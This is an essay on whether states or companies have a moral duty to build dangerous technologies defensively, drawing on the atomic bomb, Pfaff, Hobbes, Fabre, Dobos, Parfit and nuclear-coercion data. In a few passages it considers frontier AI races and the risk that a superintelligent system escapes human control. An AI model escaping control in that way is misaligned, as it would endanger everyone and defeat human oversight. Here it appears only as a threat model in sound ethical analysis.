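# Whether developers or states are obliged to build dangerous technologies defensively

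## What does it mean to be obliged to build something dangerous?

A duty to build is a moral requirement, not just permission, to develop a technology. Some philosophers, officials and companies have claimed such a duty for dangerous technologies, meaning those whose development, possession or use could cause mass harm, including to people outside the country that builds them. Nuclear and biological weapons are the older cases, and advanced artificial intelligence is the newest. The argument is usually defensive. A rival might build the technology first, and a state without it would then face threats it could not answer. Opponents reply that the rival can make the same argument, and that fear of what someone else might do is a poor reason to do it oneself.

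Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced an extreme form of this problem, as Philip Ball describes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. During the Second World War Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to tell his colleague Arthur Compton that the bomb's heat might start a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, and kill everyone on earth. But German scientists might be making a bomb for Hitler. In an account that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. The two men nevertheless decided to continue, and to work out the risk as they went.

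The danger was not real. Calculations at Los Alamos showed that such a fire would lose energy faster than it produced it, and Hans Bethe, who ran the theory group, said he had never believed in it. Ball also doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of its quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. But the choice is still useful to keep in mind, even if the lakeside scene was partly embellished for a Sunday supplement. A state believes that its rival may be building a weapon that could harm whoever builds it, and bystanders too, before anyone fires it at an enemy. Is the state permitted to build the weapon, and is it obliged to?

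The question has returned with AI, and three terms recur. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The danger resembles that of the burning air, because many researchers fear that people could lose control of such a system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loss of control would threaten both the developer and the rival.

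### Forbidden, permitted, required

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists five statuses an act can have: obligatory, permissible, impermissible, omissible and optional. Logicians can define the last four in terms of the first. An act is impermissible if it is obligatory not to do it, and permissible if it is not impermissible. It is omissible if it is not obligatory, and optional if it is both permissible and omissible.

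If building is forbidden, the state with the worrying rival must refrain. If building is permitted, in the everyday sense, the state may build or decline. If building is required, the state does wrong by declining. An argument that a state *may* build therefore doesn't settle whether it *must*, but people discussing arms races often treat the first claim as if it established the second.

"They might build it" can help show that building a dangerous technology is permitted, but it is easy to slide from there to thinking that building it is required. The main objection to making a weapon of mass harm is that it endangers people who have done nothing to deserve it. That objection loses some of its force if those people may face the danger anyway and the builder is trying to protect some of them. If the objection is removed entirely, building is no longer forbidden. To show that building is required,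 one must also show that refraining would be wrong, and "they might build it" isn't enough, because "might" covers a chance of one in fifty as well as nine in ten. A householder may buy a guard dog because burglars might come, but a neighbour who decides to live with the risk has done nothing wrong either.

A serious threat may require some response without requiring anyone to build a dangerous technology. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) discusses a remark attributed to Albert Einstein, who called his letter to President Roosevelt recommending the bomb his "one great mistake" but found "some justification" in the danger that Germany would make one. Pfaff, who teaches ethics and strategy at the US Army War College, thinks this danger made it necessary either to develop the bomb first or to find another way of neutralising Germany's advantage. That amounts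 to an obligation to build the bomb only if no other way would work. In the remark, Einstein seems to be explaining why he was allowed to sign the letter, rather than why he had to.

The guard dog comparison fails in one respect, because the neighbour risks his own silver, while a government that declines to build risks other people's safety. For that reason, Pfaff thinks leaving citizens vulnerable can be a moral failure in its own right. He does not think a rival's bad conduct entitles a state to copy it. He demands at least that states consider a new technology, even if they conclude that it is not worth the moral harm. A state could fulfil this duty to deliberate without building anything.

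A duty can be outweighed. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should still stop to help at a road accident. Similarly, a state could have a duty to build a technology and yet be right to refrain because it would harm people elsewhere. Claiming a duty to build, unlike claiming a mere permission, puts the burden of argument on those who would hold back.

### What counts as building, and as defence

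"Building" can refer to researching whether and how a technology works, developing a working version, possessing it, deploying it so that it is ready to operate, or using it. International law already applies to the early stages. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check, in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, whether its use would be illegal.

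A reason that justifies one of these acts may not justify the next. In the 1860s the Russian army acquired bullets that exploded on contact with soft surfaces, intending to use them against ammunition wagons. The war minister thought it improper to fire them at soldiers, and in 1868 Russia convened the conference in St Petersburg that banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams. Pfaff notes that the Russians had not made the bullets in order to ban them, but he takes the episode to suggest that developing a weapon without fielding it could sometimes help to get rid of it. A duty may also concern only the use of a weapon. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the philosopher Bradley Strawser holds that a military acting justly must use drones in place of crewed aircraft where it can do so without a significant loss of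 capability, because it should not expose its soldiers to needless lethal risk. This is a duty to use drones where they are available, and it would take a further argument to show that someone had to invent them.

The stage at which harm occurs also matters. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, the first test would have caused a catastrophe before any state had deployed a bomb or used one in war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related point in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they argue that nuclear weapons need humans to operate them, whereas a superintelligent system could act by itself. A promise to build but never use a technology offers some reassurance about a bomb, but much less about a system that could do its damage as soon as it runs.

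The word "defensively" needs the same care, since people use it for three quite different projects.

- **Countermeasure building** aims to learn how to protect against a thing. Before the Gulf War of 1991 the US military stockpiled pyridostigmine bromide, a drug meant to protect soldiers against nerve agent, and it obtained a waiver to give the drug without their consent. Iraq used no nerve agent, and Pfaff reports long-term side effects associated with the drug, among them fatigue and cognitive problems. So even a countermeasure can hurt the people it is for.
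- **Deterrent building** aims to discourage others from attacking or from using what they have. The United States placed nuclear weapons in Europe to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces.
- **Pre-emptive building** aims to have the thing before a rival does. The wartime fear of a German bomb is the plainest example.

The reasons for pre-emptive building, deterrents and countermeasures depend on different conditions. The reason to build pre-emptively disappears if the rival was never building the weapon or stops. The reason for a deterrent does not depend on the rival having the same weapon, as the European case shows. A countermeasure may be worth having against a small group that no threat would deter. A duty to make a drug against nerve agent does not by itself create a duty to make nerve agent, although a laboratory may find it hard to test the drug without a small amount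 of the agent.

### Who would owe it, and to whom

A state, a company and an engineer could each have a duty to build a dangerous technology, but their options differ. A state can negotiate a treaty, impose sanctions or pay for defences, so it has more ways than the others to respond to a threat without building the technology. A company cannot sign an arms control agreement, and an engineer can do little more than join a project or stay out of it. A state's duty to build also does not automatically pass to the people it would need, just as its need for an army does not oblige a particular citizen to enlist.

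Some people who build dangerous technologies do adopt the state's reason for building them as their own. Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing", according to Nautilus, but worked on it because he assumed that German scientists would have had the same idea. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI and Anthropic, have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Even if they are right, it takes a further argument to show that their own companies must build it.

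The duty might be owed to the state's citizens, to its allies (as with the American weapons in Europe), or to everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing to AGI serves a nation's interest from the claim that the nation morally ought to race. On a cosmopolitan view, which counts everybody's interests, the moral claim holds only if that nation's victory would be much better for the world.

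An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much these can differ. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence that either escapes control or makes China militarily dominant. A government that cares above all about the survival of its state considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it builds because 10% is the lower risk.

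A Brazilian would calculate the risks differently. Suppose that a Chinese system had the same one-in-ten chance of escaping control, and that American building would forestall it. Waiting then exposes humanity to a 2% risk of extinction (a tenth of 20%), while building exposes it to 10%. Chinese dominance might be very bad for Brazil, but it is hard to believe it would be as bad as extinction. Even Americans may not rank the two outcomes as their government does, since Chinese dominance would end American independence but extinction would also kill every American. Compton thought the same, if the remark attributed to him is his.

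### Why rivals build in answer to each other

By 1949 Oppenheimer had turned against the hydrogen bomb, partly because he expected it to start an arms race with the Russians. Such a race is an example of the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants war, because the rival sees a weapon and has to guess whether it was built for protection.

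How bad this is depends on what each side wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Proof that the rival has stopped does not help, because a state would still gain by building. The gains themselves have to change, for example through a penalty for breaking an agreement to stop. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only if it doubts the other's restraint. Good inspections might then be enough to prevent a race.

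How strongly "they might build it" counts as a reason to build depends heavily on whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state has a selfish reason to build whether or not it fears that its rival will. In a trust dilemma, that fear is its only reason to build, and acting on it gives its rival the same reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to AGI could start this way, as a self-fulfilling prophecy. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, a condition they consider unrealistic.

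Researchers disagree about which dilemma AI presents. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma, because a race to superintelligence would risk war, loss of control and the collapse of democratic checks at home. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the answer depends mainly on how bad the two states think a loss of control would be. As the harm they expect increases, racing can give way to a problem of trust, and eventually to a situation in which both find it rational to pause. Between these last two stages, the model includes a case where the leader pauses and the laggard gambles on overtaking it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states over risky technologies, describes a similar temptation. In its model, the laggard cuts corners when the rivals are very hostile and it is not far behind. Models like these show which choices would serve each side's interests,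 given what the modeller assumes it wants, but they do not show whether those choices are permissible.

### The main positions

Those who favour a prohibition think it applies whatever a rival does. Some philosophers hold that all weapons research is wrong. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), signed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A second camp thinks that fear of a rival can make building permissible, but not obligatory. A third thinks that building is a duty under certain conditions. Pfaff holds that developing a disruptive technology is sometimes "not only permissible, but obligatory", especially where a rival that had it could force concessions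 affecting the security and well-being of a state's citizens, and where no other remedy is less morally risky.

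## Why would a state owe it to its citizens to build?

Pfaff bases the duty to build on the social contract, the idea that a state's authority rests on terms its members accept or could accept. Protection comes first among those terms. People give up much of their freedom to defend themselves as they see fit, and in return the state agrees to defend them. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* derives a duty to build from this bargain in a few paragraphs near the end. The paper covers "disruptive" technologies, meaning those that change how rivals compete, whether or not they are advanced. The argument has the following steps.

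1. The social contract commits a state to protecting its citizens' security and well-being.
2. Some technologies would allow an adversary that had them to coerce the state into concessions that affect this security and well-being.
3. The state has an obligation to resist such coercion.
4. If having the technology would enable the state to resist, and no less morally risky alternative exists, the state should develop it.
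5. The state must then also work to prevent the technology's spread and use.

Coercion means getting someone to act or concede by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Pfaff's obvious example of a technology that could be used this way is a weapon of mass destruction. He does not think that every disadvantage creates a duty. For instance, he doubts that Russia's disruptive cyber operations against Estonia in 2007 would have justified developing a prohibited technology in response. He admits that the argument needs a fuller account of security and well-being, and without one it is hard to tell which concessions are serious enough to create a duty. Giving up a province would presumably qualify, but lowering tariffs on steel presumably wouldn't, although it might put some citizens out of work. Pfaff also offers no evidence for step 2, that such weapons have allowed anyone to extract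 concessions.

Step 4 does not follow directly from step 3. A government can resist a demand by refusing it and accepting the consequences, by sheltering its people, by relying on an ally or by threatening to retaliate. Only retaliation might require the dangerous technology, and even then a different weapon might do. Pfaff's clause about alternatives covers all of these, so a government can invoke step 4 only after it has considered them and found them inadequate or worse. He also hedges the conclusion, writing that the state "arguably" should develop the technology.

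Pfaff sometimes writes about pressure when his argument depends on obligation. He says the pressure to develop a technology is proportional to the disadvantage it would avoid, and he expects it to be overwhelming as long as adversaries are willing to go ahead. That may be a good prediction of what governments will do, but it doesn't show that they have a duty to do it. A minister who fears looking weak before an election is also under pressure to build, and nobody would call that pressure a duty.

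In a companion article from the same winter, *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (2020), Pfaff applies similar reasoning to military AI. He argues that the US Defense Department has "little choice" but to proceed, because China has vowed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and he expects it to use that lead for military purposes. He makes an exception for weapons that are evil in themselves, and he counts chemical and biological weapons among them. He concludes that AI weapons don't belong in this category, but if they did, the only right response would be to work for a ban instead of developing them. The longer paper is more lenient and would allow a state to develop a prohibited technology in order to get it banned or to deter others from using it. This is hard to reconcile with the companion article, which would forbid a state to answer a biological weapon with one of its own,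 even though weapons of mass destruction are his leading example of what triggers the duty.

### A duty that does not depend on a rival

Pfaff gives another reason for a duty to build, which would apply even if a state had no adversaries. A state arguably should pursue a technology that promotes better moral outcomes and leaves at least some people better off and nobody worse off. His example is AI that makes war more humane. To meet this standard, the state would have to mitigate the technology's bad effects until they left nobody worse off.

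A policy leaves nobody worse off, in the sense meant here, if it improves everyone's prospects beforehand. No weapon could meet this condition if it concerned how things turn out for each person. Pfaff takes the idea from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who illustrates it with a story by Bernard Williams. An officer is about to kill twenty prisoners, but offers to spare nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills one. If Jim chooses by lot, each prisoner's chance of survival rises from zero to nineteen in twenty, so each has reason to accept the lottery, including the one who will lose it. Pfaff uses the same reasoning to defend, with reservations, the waiver for the nerve-agent drug in the Gulf War. Some soldiers ended up worse off, but he thinks it would have been rational for any of them to take the drug before knowing how the war would go.

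A technology that could cause mass harm will rarely pass even this test. The soldiers who risked side effects were also the people the drug might have saved, but a family living across the border from a weapons laboratory bears some risk of an accident and gets none of the protection.

In *Moral Predators* (2010), Strawser defends a duty to use drones that also does not depend on a rival having them. He bases it on his principle of unnecessary risk. Someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to lethal danger, unless the danger helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also be just and not make the world worse. For example, a commander who has a bomb-disposal robot should not send a sergeant to defuse a mine.

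Pfaff's duty is broader than Strawser's because it covers development and considers effects on society as well as on soldiers. But Strawser's requirement not to make the world worse excludes much the same cases as Pfaff's requirement that nobody lose. Neither does much to establish a duty to build a nuclear weapon, so anyone arguing for that duty has to go back to the threat from a rival.

### Hobbes on safety and on trusting others

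For step 1, Pfaff appeals to Thomas Hobbes, arguing that even if people's only right is to preserve themselves, a state to which they entrust that right must defend them. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes does describe the sovereign's office as "the procuration of the safety of the people". He adds that safety includes, beyond "a bare preservation", all the other contentments of life that people acquire by lawful work without harming the commonwealth.

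This supports Pfaff's decision to put well-being alongside security in steps 1 and 2. If a rival used threats to take over a country's fishing grounds, it would damage something Hobbes's sovereign has a duty to look after, even if nobody died. But the broad definition also gives the sovereign more reasons not to build, because a weapons programme that impoverishes the country or poisons a valley takes away contentments of life too.

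Hobbes only partly supports the claim that the state owes this protection *to its citizens*, because he holds that the sovereign must account for the people's safety to God "and to none but Him". In his version of the social contract, subjects covenant with one another and the sovereign is not a party, so he cannot break it. A government that left its people defenceless would fail in its duty without breaking a promise to them. The subjects do have a kind of remedy, because they must obey the sovereign only as long as he can protect them. But anyone who thinks that citizens could complain of a broken agreement needs a different contract theory, such as John Locke's, in which rulers answer to the people for how they use their power.

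Hobbes is more useful on restraint. His laws of nature are rules of reason that require people to seek peace, and to give up as much of their liberty as others will give up in return. According to Hobbes, a person must always want these laws to take effect, but he has to follow them only when he has enough security that others will too. A man who kept every promise among people who kept none would make himself their prey, and laws meant for self-preservation cannot require that.

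Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, thought rulers were in the same position towards one another as people without a government. He compares kings, with their forts, garrisons and guns along their frontiers, to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other. When people distrust each other this much, he thinks the most reasonable way to become secure is anticipation, which means overpowering others before they grow dangerous. This comes close to an argument for building pre-emptively.

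These passages help defend step 4 against the complaint that a state breaks a rule it wants everyone to keep when it builds. But on their own they show only that a state may build. Hobbes distinguishes a right, which is a liberty to do something or not, from a law, which binds a person to one or the other. The duty comes from his definition of a law of nature, which forbids a man to neglect whatever he *thinks* will best preserve his life. The sovereign falls under the same law when he acts for the people. If he thinks only a certain weapon will preserve them, he does wrong by not building it.

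That conclusion is stronger than Pfaff's, but less comfortable because it depends so heavily on what the sovereign thinks. A frightened ruler with bad intelligence would have the same duty as a well-informed one, and a ruler who thought restraint would best preserve the people would have a duty not to build.

### Learning to swim

Steps 3 and 4 also concern different times. A state has to resist coercion when it comes, but a weapon can take years to build, and during those years there may be no coercion to resist. One could therefore accept a duty to resist but deny any duty to prepare.

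*War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism* (2021), by the Oxford political philosopher Cécile Fabre, offers a possible basis for a state's duty to build, though it is about standing armies rather than any particular weapon. Fabre argues that soldiers in a just war kill largely in defence of other people, and that defending others is sometimes a duty. She then asks whether a country must prepare itself to carry out that duty.

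Suppose a child is drowning in a deep pond and the only person on the shore cannot swim. He has no duty to save her, because nobody has a duty to do what he can't do. But if he could have foreseen earlier that there was a reasonably high chance of facing this situation, and could easily have learned to swim, he acted wrongly by not learning. Fabre takes this idea of a "prospective duty" from the philosopher Chiara Cordelli. If someone will have a duty to do something later, and can reasonably be expected to foresee it, he has a duty now to make sure he will be able to do it. People readily accept this about fire brigades, which have to be trained and equipped before a fire starts.

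The principle connects steps 3 and 4 of Pfaff's argument. A government that foresees coercion it will have a duty to resist should acquire the means to resist before the threat arrives. The principle would also partly extend Strawser's argument from using drones to developing them, if a commander could foresee that his soldiers would need them. But Fabre requires a reasonably high chance that the occasion will arise, and Pfaff's statement of the duty does not include this condition. A hunch that a rival might be working on something would not meet it. Fabre's example of good grounds is a region with a recent history of civil war, where reliable informants and satellite images show one faction preparing to attack another.

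She also limits the duty by how much of a burden it imposes. Nobody has to prepare if the burden would be more than one can reasonably ask of them, and nobody may prepare if doing so would impose burdens on third parties that they cannot reasonably be expected to bear. Those burdens include harms as well as money and effort. Swimming lessons endanger nobody else, but a technology that could cause mass harm beyond the builder's borders might do so during the preparation itself, for instance if a pathogen escapes from the laboratory studying it. So the principle that fills the gap in Pfaff's argument also gives a reason why the argument may fail for the technologies whose development most needs justifying.

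Suppose that keeping an army creates a risk of wrongfully harming some people, and that abolishing it creates an equal risk of failing to protect others from similar harm. Fabre also concedes that, other things being equal, a country should abolish the army in this case, because it is worse to subject someone to a risk of wrongful harm than to a risk of being wrongfully left to die. But she expects that things will often not be equal. An army may protect many more people than it endangers, the two groups may overlap, and a special obligation to some people may outweigh the general obligation not to harm others. A defender of the duty to build has to rely on one of these replies. If a weapon would protect a thousand citizens by exposing a thousand foreigners to the same danger, the defender can appeal only to the state's special obligation to its citizens.

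A state's duty to prepare is more demanding when it helped create the danger. Fabre argues that a country that sells arms to a dictatorship with a record of atrocities should expect to have to intervene one day, and can reasonably be asked to accept a greater burden to prepare. By the same reasoning, a state whose exports had helped a rival develop a dangerous weapon would owe the weapon's possible victims more protection than a state that had not contributed.

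Ned Dobos, whose book *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020) Fabre was answering, thinks the swimming example owes its appeal to unstated assumptions. In his reply, on UNSW Canberra's *International ethics* page, he points out that readers assume the child will certainly live if the bystander learns to swim and certainly die if he doesn't. He changes the example so that the chance of ever meeting a drowning child is moderate or low, and a swimmer might fail to save her or even make things worse. The bystander could also buy a portable rescue device that works slightly less often, instead of paying for lessons. Dobos doubts that there is still a duty to learn to swim in this case.

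He thinks the revised story describes most states. Many have not needed an army to repel an invader for a very long time, and armies that fight sometimes lose. Military rescues can harm the people they are meant to help, as critics say NATO's bombing of Serbia did. States can also protect themselves by other means. Costa Rica, which has no army, has rebuffed foreign invaders twice.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance a rival will threaten a country. A new weapon would defeat the threat 60% of the time and an alliance 45% of the time. The weapon would then reduce the overall risk by 1.5 percentage points more than the alliance would (10% of the 15-point difference). If building it adds a 2-point risk of an equally harmful accident, or of an attack by a rival that wants to stop the work, the citizens are safer without it, even though it is better than the alliance at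 meeting the threat.

Dobos prefers a comparison with gun ownership. In 2019, after mass shootings in Dayton and El Paso had renewed calls for gun control in the United States, a man on Twitter asked what he was supposed to do without an assault rifle if 30 to 50 feral hogs ran into his yard while his small children were playing. Dobos says the man was in effect presenting ownership of an assault rifle as a prospective duty. Describing a situation in which only a particular weapon would save one's children doesn't show that the situation is likely, or that the children are safer overall with the weapon in the house. Dobos regards national defence as a kind of insurance, and it must sometimes be rational to go without insurance unless one would pay any price for it.

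Dobos's reply mainly weakens step 4, because it adds both alternatives to building and risks of building. It also makes step 2 harder to apply, since a rival that could coerce a state may not plan to. It does less damage to Fabre's principle, which already requires a foreseeable threat and a tolerable burden. Dobos and Fabre disagree mostly about how often those conditions hold. Dobos's evidence about "most" countries does not settle the matter for a country whose neighbour is massing troops and has claimed its land for decades. But he does show that having citizens to protect is not enough to give a state a duty to build. The state must also face a particular threat and have some reason to think that the weapon would help more than the alternatives.

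Fabre thinks the burden of proof falls on people who would abolish the army. Similarly, a man who watches a child drown has to explain why he did nothing and, if he says he can't swim, why he never learned. This argument is persuasive about a pond that everyone in the area knows is dangerous, but less so about a weapon of mass harm, because the people the weapon would endanger can also demand an explanation from its builder.

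### If every state has the same duty

Any state could make the argument in steps 1 to 4. If the United States has a duty to protect its citizens from coercion, so do China and Pakistan. When one state builds a weapon for protection, its neighbours may believe it could also use the weapon to coerce them, so by doing its duty the state can make step 2 true for them. This is the security dilemma again, except that each government responds to the other because it thinks it is morally required to.

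Suppose two states of equal size each face a 10% risk of catastrophe. If one of them builds a certain weapon, the risk to its own citizens falls by four percentage points, because the weapon deters the other state, and the risk to the other state's citizens rises by six.

| | State B refrains | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A refrains** | A: 10%, B: 10% | A: 16%, B: 6% |
| **State A builds** | A: 6%, B: 16% | A: 12%, B: 12% |

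Governments A and B each protect their own people better by building, whatever the other does. But if both build, both peoples face a 12% risk instead of the 10% they would face if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although neither government is being selfish.

If many states build, their own citizens can end up worse off even when each state does little harm to any one foreign country. For example, ten states might each lower the risk to their own citizens by four percentage points while raising the risk in every other country by half a point. Each government then does its own people eight times as much good as it does harm to any one foreign population. But when all ten build, the other nine states add four and a half points to each country's risk, so the risk rises by half a point overall.

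Derek Parfit examined cases of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if everybody achieves the aims it gives them less well when everybody successfully follows it than if nobody had followed it. In one of his examples, two parents cannot communicate, and each can save either his own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Common-sense morality tells parents to put their own children first. If both do so, both children suffer the greater harm.

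The problem arises because common-sense morality gives the two parents different aims. If they shared the aim of sparing both children as much harm as possible, each would save the other's child. Similarly, a government that counted everybody's safety equally would not build in the case shown in the table above, because building makes its own people four points safer and its neighbours six points less safe. A duty to protect one's own citizens gives each government a different aim, so the duty can be self-defeating.

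Parfit did not think that this refutes every theory it applies to. It does not refute the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interests, because that theory is only about what each individual should do, whereas a morality is usually meant to be a good code for everyone to live by. So the table is no objection to a government that builds the weapon simply out of self-interest, but it is a problem for one that claims a moral duty of a kind that all states have, because people would be less well protected if every state followed that duty than if none did.

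Pfaff warns of a "self-defeating dynamic" in which states let necessity override their moral commitments, weaken the rules of international conduct and make war more likely, leaving their citizens in greater danger. His argument includes two safeguards against this. Step 4 requires that no less morally risky alternative exist. If A and B could agree not to build and could each check that the other was complying, that agreement would be such an alternative, and there would be no duty to build. Step 5 requires a state that does build to work against the weapon's spread and use, which Pfaff includes because he fears an arms race. He is somewhat encouraged that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

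Step 5 has the odd consequence, however, that if A has built the weapon and B now faces coercion, B may have a duty to build it too, while A has a duty to stop B. These duties don't contradict each other, just as the duties of opposing barristers don't. But barristers have a judge to decide between them, whereas A and B don't, so their duties could lead them to fight. A would have more standing to ask B not to build if it offered to limit its own weapons in return.

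A Hobbesian would reply that the objection shows only what A and B should do together, and A cannot choose for both. If A refrains while B builds, A's citizens face a 16% risk instead of 12%, and A has made them prey to B, as Hobbes warned. On this view, A's conscience requires it to sincerely want neither side to build, but A has no duty to refrain first.

The reply is good but limited, and Parfit's remedy allows for it. He proposed revising common-sense morality so that, when it defeats itself, people do what is better for everyone's children, but in practice he made this depend on whether enough others would do the same. Hobbes takes a similar view on that point, and neither asks a state to sacrifice its citizens for a restraint that nobody else shares.

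But a state that invokes Hobbes must also seek peace as far as it has hope of obtaining it, since that is his first law of nature, so it cannot just assume that its rival would refuse an agreement. Hobbes adds that a man who has sufficient security that others will keep the laws of nature, and does not keep them himself, is seeking war. A duty to build would therefore lapse once inspections gave the state that security. Each government would have to judge for itself whether they did, and those that wanted the weapon anyway would be hard to satisfy.

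Hobbes also thought that sovereigns keeping their guns trained on each other caused less misery than a war of all against all among individuals, because the sovereigns meanwhile uphold the industry of their subjects. In his view, individuals need a common power over them partly because even the weakest can kill the strongest. He was writing about forts and cannon, and a technology with which a small state could destroy a large one would put states in a position more like that of individuals. His reasoning would then favour a common authority over the weapon. Without one, by the same reasoning, states would have little hope of being safe, however dutifully they build.

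The Hobbesian reply depends on the assumption that a state that refrains alone leaves its citizens in more danger than if it had built too. That is true in the table by stipulation, but it would be false of a technology that added more danger at home than it removed. If the first atomic test could have set fire to the atmosphere, the American government would not have needed to wait for Germany to hold back before cancelling the test.

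## Can a rival with a dangerous technology coerce a state that lacks it?

A duty to resist coercion gives a state reason to build a weapon only if a rival could use that weapon to coerce the state. Pfaff assumes that some weapons would give a rival this power. Political scientists have tested this assumption for nuclear weapons and disagree about the results, partly because they disagree about which cases to count.

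### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent accounts of coercion start from one that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another if it wants to stop the other from doing something and announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than refraining. The other party must also believe the announcement and refrain at least partly to avoid the consequence.

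Suppose a large state threatens to shell its neighbour's port unless the neighbour leaves an alliance. If the neighbour leaves out of fear, the large state has coerced it. If the neighbour stays and loses the port, then on Nozick's account the large state has only attempted coercion. A government deciding whether to arm has to consider attempted coercion too, since people in a state that refuses a demand may suffer more than people in one that gives in.

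Nozick also had to distinguish threats from offers, because a robber and a company selling a life-saving drug could both say "your money or your life." A threat would leave the recipient worse off than some baseline, and an offer would not. The baseline could be what the recipient expects or what he is morally entitled to. In one of Nozick's cases, an owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer if the baseline is the beating the slave expects, but a threat if it is the treatment he is entitled to. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the recipient prefers.

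States often disagree about the baseline for judging whether a proposal is a threat. Suppose a country has sold its neighbour cheap gas for thirty years and now says it will charge the market price unless the neighbour closes a radio station. The neighbour will call this a threat, and the supplier will say it is ending a favour. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer holds that a proposal is coercive if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. He would therefore side with the supplier unless it owed its neighbour cheap gas.

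Pfaff needs some test of this kind. He doubts that the cyber operations against Estonia would justify a prohibited technology, but he leaves the reason open. The operations followed the Estonian government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial, and Estonia did not move it back. Pfaff might think that the harm was too small or too brief, that Estonia conceded nothing, or that a prohibited weapon would be too terrible a remedy.

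These reasons would put the threshold in different places. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* also describes a 2015 power cut that left about 40 million people in Turkey without electricity. Pfaff attributes it to Iranian hackers, though this is disputed. If the size of the harm matters most, this case comes much closer to the threshold than Estonia's. If concessions matter most, it also falls short, because Pfaff describes the attack as payback and mentions no demand. A rival that gained a valuable fishing ground by a threat it never carried out would have extracted a concession without doing any physical damage.

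### Stopping an act and forcing one

A state that threatens to bomb anyone who invades it is using deterrence, which aims to stop an act. If it threatens to bomb its neighbour unless the neighbour hands over some islands, it is trying to force an act, which the strategist Thomas Schelling called compellence. Scholars long paid far more attention to deterrence. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser reports that a search of security studies articles published between 1960 and 2006 found 152 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

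Nozick's account covers both compelling a state to act and deterring it from acting, since forcing a state to give up islands amounts to stopping it from keeping them. The distinction still matters for the evidence, because an aggressor can use deterrence too. It might seize a neighbour's islands with ordinary troops and then threaten a nuclear strike on anyone who tries to take them back. The neighbour would lose the islands even though the nuclear threat had not compelled anyone to hand them over.

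### What the record of nuclear threats shows

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, concluded that nuclear weapons do not help states compel others, although they may help deter them. They gave a fuller account in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. Both works use a dataset that Sechser compiled of more than 200 threats from 1918 to 2001. In each case, a challenger demanded a change to the status quo and threatened force, either in words or by moving troops. Sechser left out demands between states already at war.

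The 210 episodes in the book's version contain 242 pairs of challenger and target, because states sometimes make a threat together. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target complied with every demand and the challenger used no force.

| Comparison | Success with nuclear weapons or monopoly | Success otherwise |
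|---|---|---|
| Nuclear challengers and all others | 20% | 32% |
| Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over the target and all others | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear and non-nuclear challengers, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |

The last two rows are estimates from statistical models that also account for conventional strength, the stakes and the history of conflict between the two states. The difference in the third row is small enough to be chance. The result is therefore that nuclear weapons make no detectable difference to whether threats work, which is not evidence that they make threats weaker. This result hardly changed when Sechser and Fuhrmann measured the size of arsenals instead of possession, or when they counted partial compliance and threats followed by limited fighting as successes.

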